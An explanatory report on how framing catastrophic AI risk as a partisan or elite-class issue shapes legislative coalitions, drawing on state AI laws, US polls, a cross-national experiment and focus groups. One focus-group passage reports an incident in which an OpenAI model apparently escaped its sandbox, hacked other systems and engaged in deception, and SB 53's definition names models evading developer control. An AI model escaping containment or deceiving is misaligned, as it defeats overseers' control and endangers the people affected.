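# How partisan and class framing of AI risk shapes legislative coalitions

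## What does it mean to tie AI risk to party or class?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, extreme damage or a loss of human control, through misuse or its own behaviour. Warnings about it mostly concern the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, known as frontier AI, and the companies that build them. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have all debated laws to reduce the risk. Passing such a law takes votes from people who disagree about much else, and who usually notice who is giving a warning about AI. Some conclude that AI safety is the cause of one party. Others connect it with class, which in this debate usually means a small circle of technology executives, investors and donors against everyone else, and seldom employers against workers.

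"AI risk" can have a much narrower meaning in law than in conversation. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, counts a risk as catastrophic if there is a real and foreseeable chance that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A New York bill of the same year did too, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states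 to enact laws* (2025). These definitions exclude job losses and biased hiring software, which may be what someone has in mind when telling a pollster that AI is worrying.

### Messengers and culprits

A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes one cause, culprit or remedy stand out. Entman (1993) argues in *Framing* that a speaker can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as a problem, communist rebels as the source and US support for the other side as the answer.

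In the elites-as-messengers frame, AI risk is something that tech executives and wealthy donors warn about. Speakers who think the executives are sincere treat them as insiders who know the technology well, and the remedy is to listen. Others think the executives are selfish and see the warning itself as the problem. They say the executives exaggerate the danger to make their product sound powerful, or to obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, and their remedy is to vote the rules down.

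In the frame of elites as culprits, executives and investors create the danger and profit from it, and the remedy is to restrict them. The same person can appear in both frames, such as an executive who testifies that AI could kill millions and then goes back to building it.

The selfish version of the messenger frame relies on the idea of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. In the classic model, established firms support strict requirements such as licences because these keep newcomers out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, warns that lawmakers rushing to protect the public from a perceived threat from AI may end up serving large technology companies, which have more resources and more at stake than a diffuse public. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition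 that suits the culprit frame, under which capture can also produce weak rules or none.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom were then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. Most feared too little regulation rather than too much, and most did not think industry had already captured US policy. Although it argues against a central government regulator, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the main industry narratives were complaints about red tape and stifled innovation. This evidence fits companies lobbying for less regulation better than companies feigning fear of AI to get more,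 though it cannot establish any one executive's motives. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly when the company making them stands to gain.

### What each frame predicts

If AI risk is framed as something billionaires worry about, a voter who distrusts billionaires will probably worry less about it and be less supportive of safety laws. If it is framed as something billionaires are causing, the same voter will probably worry more and want the laws. Most of the argument over whether class language helps is about these opposite effects. But people tend to believe statements that go against the speaker's interest, so an executive who warns about his own product may gain credibility if listeners don't think he profits from the warning.

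The culprit frame might also raise salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters when they decide how to vote, as distinct from what they think of it. It gives a candidate somebody to run against. (Entman uses the word differently, for how noticeable a piece of information is to an audience.)

For Democratic legislators, the culprit frame fits existing commitments to consumer protection and antitrust, so they should lose little by adopting it. The messenger frame is more awkward for them, because a Democrat who suspects regulatory capture can oppose a safety bill without looking soft on technology companies, and can work on bills about jobs or discrimination instead.

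Republican legislators have the opposite problem. Many are used to listening to business, and a warning from executives may reassure them that companies can accept a rule. When advocates treat executives as culprits, a vote for the rule becomes a vote against business. That should attract populist Republicans who already dislike large technology companies and put off many of the rest. A partisan cue, a party leader's signal to supporters about which side of an issue is theirs, could override all of this in either party. If a leader attacks a safety bill as the project of the other side's donors, members who like its contents have a reason to vote against it.

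Frontier companies will probably accept being the messenger as long as they get to help draft the rules. Start-ups and their investors, who would gain least from strict rules, will probably be the keenest to spread the selfish version. The culprit frame gives all of them a common opponent. The early state laws suggest that it also matters whether other businesses join them.

### Why AI policy began with little party conflict

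*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) attributes the early lack of partisan conflict over AI to the issue's novelty. Between 2019 and 2022, AI had no settled definition as a political problem, no cues from party leaders, no fixed alliances and no obvious institutional home. Bill sponsors could therefore attach it to whichever policy subsystem offered the easiest politics, a practice the paper calls subsystem shopping. A policy subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and habitual arguments around an established topic such as insurance or criminal justice.

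In a December 2021 survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators, 129 offices in 44 states replied, about 2 percent. General concern about AI differed little by party. About 65 percent of respondents preferred to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant party gap, and 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans agreed that its social and ethical risks were a major concern. The parties differed more on method, with 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans wanting formal government regulation. Republicans also ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did among the groups worth hearing from. The percentages are rough because so few offices replied, and none in California or Texas.

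The same study follows four state laws, in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, and identifies four triggers that can turn agreement into party conflict. One is how the problem is defined. In Idaho in 2019, Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill on software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could carry racial bias, but some members denied there was any. Supporters then argued instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. Legislators removed the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, kept the requirement to open the records, and passed the bill unanimously.

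The choice of policy tool can also trigger partisan division. In 2019, Illinois required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews, and both parties backed the bill. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied solely on AI to pick candidates for in-person interviews to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. A small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

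Another element is which stakeholders take part in the debate. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two agents opposed Colorado's 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI or demanded radical changes to it. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, no academic testified, and it passed on a party-line vote. When Colorado restricted facial recognition a year later, six academics supported the bill, only two industry witnesses opposed it, and the Republicans split.

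That second Colorado law also illustrates the last trigger, the subsystem an issue falls under. Policing divides the parties. In the survey, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police AI outweighed the benefits. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which made it harder to treat as another fight about crime.

Two Colorado votes show how Republicans responded to different business opposition, which bears on the culprit frame. Businesses that used AI opposed the insurance bill together, and Republicans followed them. On facial recognition, developers were nearly alone in their opposition, and Republicans did not unite behind them. Blaming developers may therefore lose few Republican votes so long as other businesses do not feel accused too. In Idaho, the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers whose business the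 software threatened, was central to drafting the bill. This differs from the usual idea of capture because the industry shaped a rule on someone else's product to its own advantage.

None of the four laws concerned catastrophic risk, so they are evidence about how party conflict starts but not about how it looks for frontier AI. Jacobson and colleagues think the opening has since narrowed, as lobbying has become better coordinated and bills have moved from notices and consent to heavier obligations.

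Surveys of local officials suggest that the parties may still have been converging on AI regulation in 2022 and 2023. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in 2023, after it. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. Different people answered each time, and the difference between the two parties' changes was not statistically significant, so the narrowing is only suggestive. Like the state legislators, these officials mostly agreed across party lines about what AI would do and disagreed about policy.

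### What a bill has to get through

How much a party split matters depends on how many votes a bill needs from the other side. A bill in an American state needs a majority in each chamber, plus either the governor's assent or enough votes to override a veto. A party that meets these requirements can legislate alone, as Colorado's Democrats did on insurance, but a governor may veto a bill from their own party. In 2024 California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53 that a Democratic legislature had passed. He then convened a working group, and SB 53 was an attempt to turn its recommendations into law, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. A federal law or order can also override or block state laws, which is called preemption.

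A majority can pass almost anything through the House, but most bills need 60 of 100 votes to advance in the Senate because the filibuster lets the minority party block legislation (Phillips, 2026, *The debate over ending the filibuster in the Senate*). Republicans held 53 Senate seats in July 2026. President Trump has pressed them to abolish the filibuster, and some senators have put their positions on it in writing (Roll Call, 2026, *The not-so-secret filibuster society*). Democrats take over the majority on January 3, 2027. According to a partisan opinion column in Raw Story, *This fix would force Trump into a suicidal move* (2026), they will have at least four votes more than they need to end the filibuster, or about 55. Unless they end it, they will need Republican votes to pass a frontier AI law. Either way, they will need the president's signature or two thirds of both chambers to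 override a veto.

The European Parliament's 720 members sit in political groups that bring together national parties of similar outlook. No group comes close to half the seats, and members can break with their group, so supporters of each law have to build a majority for it. Only the European Commission can formally propose a law, and the Council, where national ministers sit, must also agree to it.

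In the United Kingdom, the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and the standing orders give its business priority on most days. A bill that ministers oppose seldom gets the time to pass, even if many members of other parties support it. Backbenchers can bring their own bills on a few Fridays a year, but a handful of opponents can block most of them by talking until time runs out. Cross-party support there matters mainly as a way to put pressure on ministers.

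### Measuring party conflict in votes

A roll-call vote records each legislator's choice by name, which makes it possible to calculate the party difference, the gap in percentage points between the shares of two parties' voting members who voted yes. Suppose a chamber has 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans. All the Democrats vote, and 54 of them (90 percent) vote yes. Only 20 Republicans vote, and 12 of them (60 percent) vote yes. The party difference is 30 points. But where a bill needs a majority of all members, an absence has the same effect as a no. Counting the 20 absent Republicans as no votes lowers Republican support to 30 percent and doubles the party difference to 60 points.

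Even a tiny gap between the parties' votes does not show that a sponsor found the right frame. In Idaho, supporters stopped talking about bias, but legislators also removed the bias requirement from the bill. Either change could have won over the doubters, and the vote does not show which one did. Colorado's two bills differed in framing, but also in the industry affected, the witnesses and the year.

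Roll calls are also a selective record, because leaders mostly bring up bills that they expect to pass. A bill that a bad frame killed early never gets a roll call. Jacobson and colleagues studied only enacted laws and acknowledge that they could not observe cases in which party conflict stopped a bill. A frame's appearance in speeches also doesn't prove that it influenced anyone, a caution Entman gives about texts and their audiences. Legislators also consider their leaders, donors and districts. An experiment that shows randomly chosen people different versions of a message can isolate the effect of a frame, but it measures survey opinions, which are very different from floor votes.

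## Do people divide over AI risk by party or by class?

In American polls, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans say they want more regulation of AI. Democrats are more worried about AI, by 5 to 25 points depending on the question and the month. Income also matters, but more for whether people like AI than for whether they want it regulated.

These gaps are less precise than they look. A typical national poll covers one or two thousand people, so each party's figure rests on a few hundred. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports margins of error of 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans in a poll of 1,165 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The gap between two such figures has a margin of about 8 points, and a change in that gap from one such poll to the next has a margin of about 11.

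### Danger, regulation, trust and China

Most Americans see some danger in AI, and Democrats and Republicans differ most in how often they choose the strongest answers. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on an October 1–5 survey by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 46 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI. The gap was twice as large in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September 18–21 poll, where 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious".

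Anxiety about AI covers far more than catastrophic risk. Navigator's respondents most often chose "safety and security" as a top concern, but that category included scams as well as dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. Quinnipiac University asked more directly in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, and 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, also worried that AI models would harm people on their own. They wanted to slow development but not stop it.

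Majorities of both parties want more AI regulation, but the Democratic majority is larger. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted between February 17 and March 20, in which 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, reported on October 7 in International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans backed stricter regulation. Navigator's October figures were 74 percent for Democrats, 61 percent for Republicans and 56 percent for independents. Annenberg's wider partisan gap may be partly due to its wording, since a Republican who says the government has done too little is criticising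 a Republican administration.

Trust in AI companies is low overall, but higher among Republicans than Democrats. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, covered in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), nearly three in four said technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm. The parties have moved apart in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026, Axios reported. The gap was only 1 point for Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

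According to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 65 percent of the public did not know OpenAI's Sam Altman and 83 percent did not know Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Elon Musk is much better known. His net favourability, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share, was −20 overall but +31 among Republicans. Mark Zuckerberg's was −26 overall and −12 among Republicans. Musk's popularity among Republicans complicates the elites-as-culprits frame, because an attack on tech billionaires in general may remind them of him.

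Republican support for caution on AI weakens when competition with China is at stake. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents to September's Politico Poll saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity. Respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead over other countries. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, describes a similar pattern in AP-NORC's October poll. Most Democrats and Republicans agreed that the government should keep AI under human control and protect workers, but Republicans were more likely to rate competing with China as highly important. Quinnipiac's respondents, who were asked about a slowdown without reference to any rival,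 backed independent safety standards by 86 to 9 percent "even if it slows down AI development". Many Republicans probably accept a slower industry but object to a foreign country overtaking it.

### The September warnings and Trump's reply

September 2026 comes close to a natural test of a partisan cue, because the president dismissed warnings from inside the AI industry within days. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that around September 9, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their own products posed an existential risk. By September 12, Amodei and other AI leaders had called for a slowdown. On September 13, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

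Trump went further the next day. He wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and listed it with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. His supporters see those as attacks by the other side, so the comparison presented the AI warnings as another one. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. He was treating the executives' warnings as baffling and assuming that strict rules would hurt their companies, rather than accusing them of regulatory capture.

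The cue soon became less clear. On September 29 Trump met AI executives at the White House, argued that their companies should "self-regulate", and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". A majority told Navigator that they had heard little or nothing about the order.

If the cue worked, Republicans should have become less worried relative to Democrats after September 14. The clearest sign that they did comes from polling on the pace of AI development. In a poll of 1,604 adult citizens from May 29 to June 1, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (The Economist/YouGov, 2026; YouGov, 2026). In AP-NORC's October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. The gap grew from 5 points to roughly 25, much more than sampling error would normally produce.

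The two polls came from different organisations, though, and pollsters recruit people and define partisans differently. Some, such as Annenberg, count independents who lean towards a party as partisans. Different answer options are a less likely explanation. Some people were undecided in YouGov's poll and almost none were in AP-NORC's, but having fewer undecided people should raise the shares giving other answers, and the Republican share saying "too fast" fell.

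Navigator asked the same question about AI several times, which avoids the problem of comparing pollsters. Republicans' net favourability towards AI was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 at the start of October. There is only weak evidence that the warnings alarmed Republicans and the president then reassured them, although these figures would fit that explanation. Navigator's September interviews may have taken place before or after Trump's post. The whole sample's net rating also rose, by 10 points, and that of men over 55 moved by 22. If Navigator interviewed about as many Republicans as AP-NORC did in July, the margin of error on a change in their net rating would be about 16 points, as large as the rise from September to October.

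Support for regulation hardly shows the pattern. The party gap was 24 points in Annenberg's spring survey, and 19 and 13 points in the two October polls. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters online on September 15 and 16, immediately after the post. It found that 73 percent of Republicans still said they prioritised safety over innovation, compared with 80 percent of Democrats. Although 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy. Another 42 percent were unsure about it, which left him room to persuade them later.

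| Question | Poll and 2026 dates | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb 17–Mar 20 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, Sept 15–16 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, Sept 18–21 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
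| More anxious than hopeful | Navigator Research, Oct 1–5 | 46% | 34% | 12 |
| Want more regulation | Navigator Research, Oct 1–5 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Want stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, via International Business Times, published Oct 7 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, via Fortune, published Oct 8 | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

The party gap in alarm probably grew between the spring and October, while the gap on regulation did not. Trump's post cannot explain all of that growth, because the parties were already moving apart. In the Axios Harris poll in May, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. The post also did not stop the issue from gaining salience. According to Navigator, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress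 rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. Inflation and the cost of living remained far ahead at 61 percent.

### Income, education and occupation

Americans with higher incomes tend to view AI more favourably. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters on April 17–20, 43 percent had a favourable view of AI and 54 percent an unfavourable one. The favourable share was 54 percent among households with incomes of $100,000 or more and 53 percent among Republicans, while 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavourable view. Party and income overlap, and the results for each do not control for the other, so the poll does not show which matters more. After its April 2025 survey, Quinnipiac University (2025) also noted that lower-income Americans tend to see AI as a threat and higher-income Americans tend to see it as a benefit.

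Feeling economically insecure seems to matter as well. In Navigator's poll, 49 percent of people who were worried about their own finances or the national economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29 percent of economically confident people. That 20-point gap is larger than the poll's 12-point party gap. But economic worry is an imperfect measure of class, because people tend to judge the national economy more harshly when the other party holds the White House. Some Democrats are therefore counted as economically insecure because of their party.

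Concern about AI does not consistently rise or fall with education. In the Fox poll, women without a college degree were among the groups most hostile to AI, with 60 percent viewing it unfavourably. In Navigator's poll, college-educated women stood out, with 51 percent more anxious than hopeful and 19 percent more hopeful than anxious. The polls asked different questions, and a person can dislike AI without being anxious about it, but neither result suggests that worry about AI is confined to one educational class.

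Concerns about work are another possible sign of a class divide, but they too split by party. Annenberg found that 41 percent of employed people, including 50 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans, were worried about losing their job or hours to AI. Democrats may be more exposed to AI, since more of them are graduates in office jobs. They may also be more pessimistic about a technology that a Republican president promotes.

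Americans think AI will reward some classes at the expense of others. In an Economist/YouGov poll, respondents expected high earners and tech giants to gain while low-paid workers were at risk, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development*. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of registered voters said AI threatened American workers, and 73 percent said large corporations did. A campaign that blames elites could therefore draw on widespread public concern, but that concern is mostly about wages and jobs.

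### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose between safety and innovation, whereas ordinary polls let them ask for both. In their conjoint experiment, respondents compared packages whose features varied at random, so that researchers could work out how much each feature affected the choice. The survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults in December 2025, at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

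Each respondent saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three pairs, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field. The proposals varied in their purpose (strengthening people's safety against AI harms or strengthening technological innovation in AI), who would develop them (government authorities or technology firms) and where they would apply (nationally or internationally). Respondents picked the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale.

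The researchers calculated how often people chose a proposal when it had a given feature. With two proposals in each pair, a feature that makes no difference scores 50 percent. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 percent. That 12-point gap was roughly four times the gap on either of the other features. It understates the preference a little, because in about 43 percent of pairs the two proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. Where the purposes differed, people must have chosen safety about six times in ten. The preference held in all three fields. It was strongest in the UK, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China.

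Neither support for regulating AI nor choices between the packages varied with political ideology, although Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would be keener on government regulation. How people saw AI mattered much more. Those who regarded it as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally gave more weight to safety. The ideology measure combined three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. It is not the same as American party identity, and an average over seven countries could hide a divide in one of them. Still, the result fits the American polls, in which people in both parties want rules.

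Support for regulating AI rose with education and income, and occupation made no significant difference. Elite respondents, defined as those with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, preferred rules made by governments over rules made by firms more strongly than everyone else did, but they favoured safety over innovation less strongly. So well-off professionals are more convinced that AI needs rules, and also more willing for those rules to serve innovation.

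Ordinary citizens gave AI safety more weight than elites did. This is evidence against the idea, which the elites-as-messengers frame encourages, that AI safety is mainly a concern of well-off people. But the comparison was exploratory, and the elites were professionals and managers, hardly any of whom can have been technology billionaires. The proposals also concerned jobs, police and weapons, and "safety" in them covered any harm from AI.

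### How wording and sponsors change the numbers

The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac's 73 percent were "concerned", and the Politico Poll's 63 percent saw a "real possibility". Only 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled from May 29 to June 3 called human extinction because of AI likely, according to Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The September warnings may explain some of the difference, but someone who puts the chance at one in twenty can truthfully be concerned, call extinction a real possibility and deny that it is likely. Just 6 percent of Jain's respondents named AI as one of their top two issues. That figure is hard to compare with Navigator's 21 percent in October because Navigator let people choose five.

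Offering a "not sure" option can make two different results look the same. In February, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 16 percent were not sure. AP-NORC's figure in October was 64 percent, with almost nobody undecided. Among the Pew respondents who had an opinion, about 75 percent said "too quickly", so the share may have fallen by October. The fall would be smaller than this comparison suggests, because some of Pew's undecided respondents would have said "about right" if pressed.

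Where a poll question mentions China can affect how people answer it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The Politico question presented falling behind as a consequence of caution, and opinion split. The Fox question let respondents choose careful development without acknowledging that the United States might lose anything by it.

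Polls disagree about which party handles AI better. Fox's April poll had Democrats leading by 51 to 46 percent, with nearly everyone picking a side. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on September 15 that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a lead of 42 to 40, within the margin of error. In October Navigator had Democrats ahead of "Trump and Republicans" by 32 to 23, while 44 percent trusted neither side or were unsure. Naming Trump probably reduced support for the Republican side, since 52 percent of respondents disapproved of his handling of AI. Annenberg instead asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump. The gap between the parties was 65 points on AI regulation, the smallest of the eight issues tested.

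A sponsor with a stake can influence a poll without misreporting anything, by choosing which questions to ask and which results to publish. Navigator advises progressives on messaging, and a Democratic lead on AI is useful to its audience. But on regulation, its party gap was the smallest of the three. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, which covers random sampling error but not any effect of the sponsor's or pollster's question wording.

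## Do warnings persuade voters when they come from tech executives?

Engagious, a message-testing firm, ran the closest test of this question in focus groups in the summer of 2026. In one round, the script cited tech executives who had warned of catastrophe. In the next, it described a real incident instead, and participants found the danger more plausible. Other researchers have tested alarming headlines, populist slogans and candidates' positions on AI, but hardly anyone has varied who delivers the warning. The tests also measure different things, and a message that makes people more worried can fail to make them support a law or vote for whoever proposes it.

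### Musk, Altman and Amodei in the focus groups

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages persuade them or put them off. The script was meant to start with harms people already worried about, move on to catastrophic risk and finish with proposals for regulation.

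In the first round, participants were told to take catastrophic risk seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies that make the technology, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced this argument with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, which had rattled Washington by September, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

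Distrust of tech executives doesn't easily explain how conservatives responded to Musk's warning. Republicans like him far more than other Americans do, so if listeners simply followed their feelings about the speaker, his warning should have persuaded conservatives more than liberals. Altman and Amodei were unknown to most of the public. Engagious says participants in the first round saw the danger as conjecture, which suggests that conservatives doubted the evidence at least as much as they doubted the executives. The executives' warnings were predictions, whereas the Hugging Face incident had already happened.

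The script also changed in other ways between rounds. The second version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded with references to *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The incident also made a better story than a list of warnings. The Effective Altruism Forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggests that vivid accounts raise concern more than abstract ones, particularly when they put a human face on the danger. The same incident might have worked just as well if Altman had told it.

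Engagious does not report how many people took part or who paid for the research. Focus groups usually have about ten members, so each round probably included around 40 people, half of them conservative. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to the two scripts, and a few unusually sceptical people in July could account for much of the difference.

The finding about policy may matter more for legislation. First-round participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The measures in the recommended message include government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and stronger export controls on chips. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that nothing would make China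 restrain itself, but most of them still supported a binding international agreement. Liberals were more likely to doubt that companies would obey the rules or government would enforce them competently.

### Believing the warning and distrusting the speaker

People can believe an executive's warning without trusting him to manage the risk. Between March 23 and April 3, 2026, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 American adults open-ended questions and recorded their spoken answers. One question quoted Elon Musk calling AI an existential risk and more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and asked whether respondents trusted him to manage the risks. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports that many respondents took the warnings seriously but a majority did not trust him. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was building the technology he warned about. A sizeable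 minority thought his intelligence and record made him better suited than most to manage the risks.

That combination of belief and distrust suits the elites-as-culprits frame because a campaigner can quote an executive's warning as an admission, then argue for restricting his company. Slingshot also told respondents that an unnamed AI executive had said AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and 48 percent expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. Slingshot did not attribute the same prediction to an economist or a union leader for any respondents, so it is unknown how much the executive as a source affected their reaction.

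Voters tend to reject reassurance about AI from tech leaders. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports a March 2026 survey of 2,716 people in which only 26 percent trusted leaders in government and technology who said AI would not cause widespread job losses, and 67 percent distrusted them. This fits the idea that people discount statements that serve the speaker's interest. It does not show that they believe the same leaders' warnings, because people who distrust these leaders may dismiss both.

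An executive's warning may be more convincing when it hurts the company. Slingshot Strategies reports that Anthropic won praise across party lines for refusing to lift its safeguards on surveillance and weapons, a refusal for which the government blacklisted it. The evidence of Republican praise is thin, though, because the admirers quoted in *FOCUS POLL*, the firm's announcement of the results, are all Democrats.

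A proper test would show people the same warning, attributed at random to different speakers. Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, used this design in 2025 for messages about AI's environmental impact, attributing them to either a scientist or a journalist. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of executives' warnings about catastrophic risk.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Safety groups have now turned to creators on social media because much of the public gets its information there.

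### Extinction warnings and other worries

Some critics of tech executives say that talk of extinction suits the companies because it draws attention away from the harm AI does now. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk does draw attention away. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and preregistered them by publishing their hypotheses and methods beforehand. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

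Participants in three groups each saw five news headlines with short introductions, all on the group's assigned topic, which was existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

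Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms. In the second study, they lowered the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which suggests they distracted people from immediate harms. But this result fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for the large number of hypotheses, and the third study found no such effect. Regardless of which headlines they read, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

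The experiment is good evidence against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. It cannot rule out distraction in a legislature, where a hearing on one subject takes time from another. The headlines also came from an imitation newspaper, not from an executive with a commercial interest. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI governance in the second study, but the published article concentrates on beliefs about risk, so it does not show that more alarming headlines increased support for rules.

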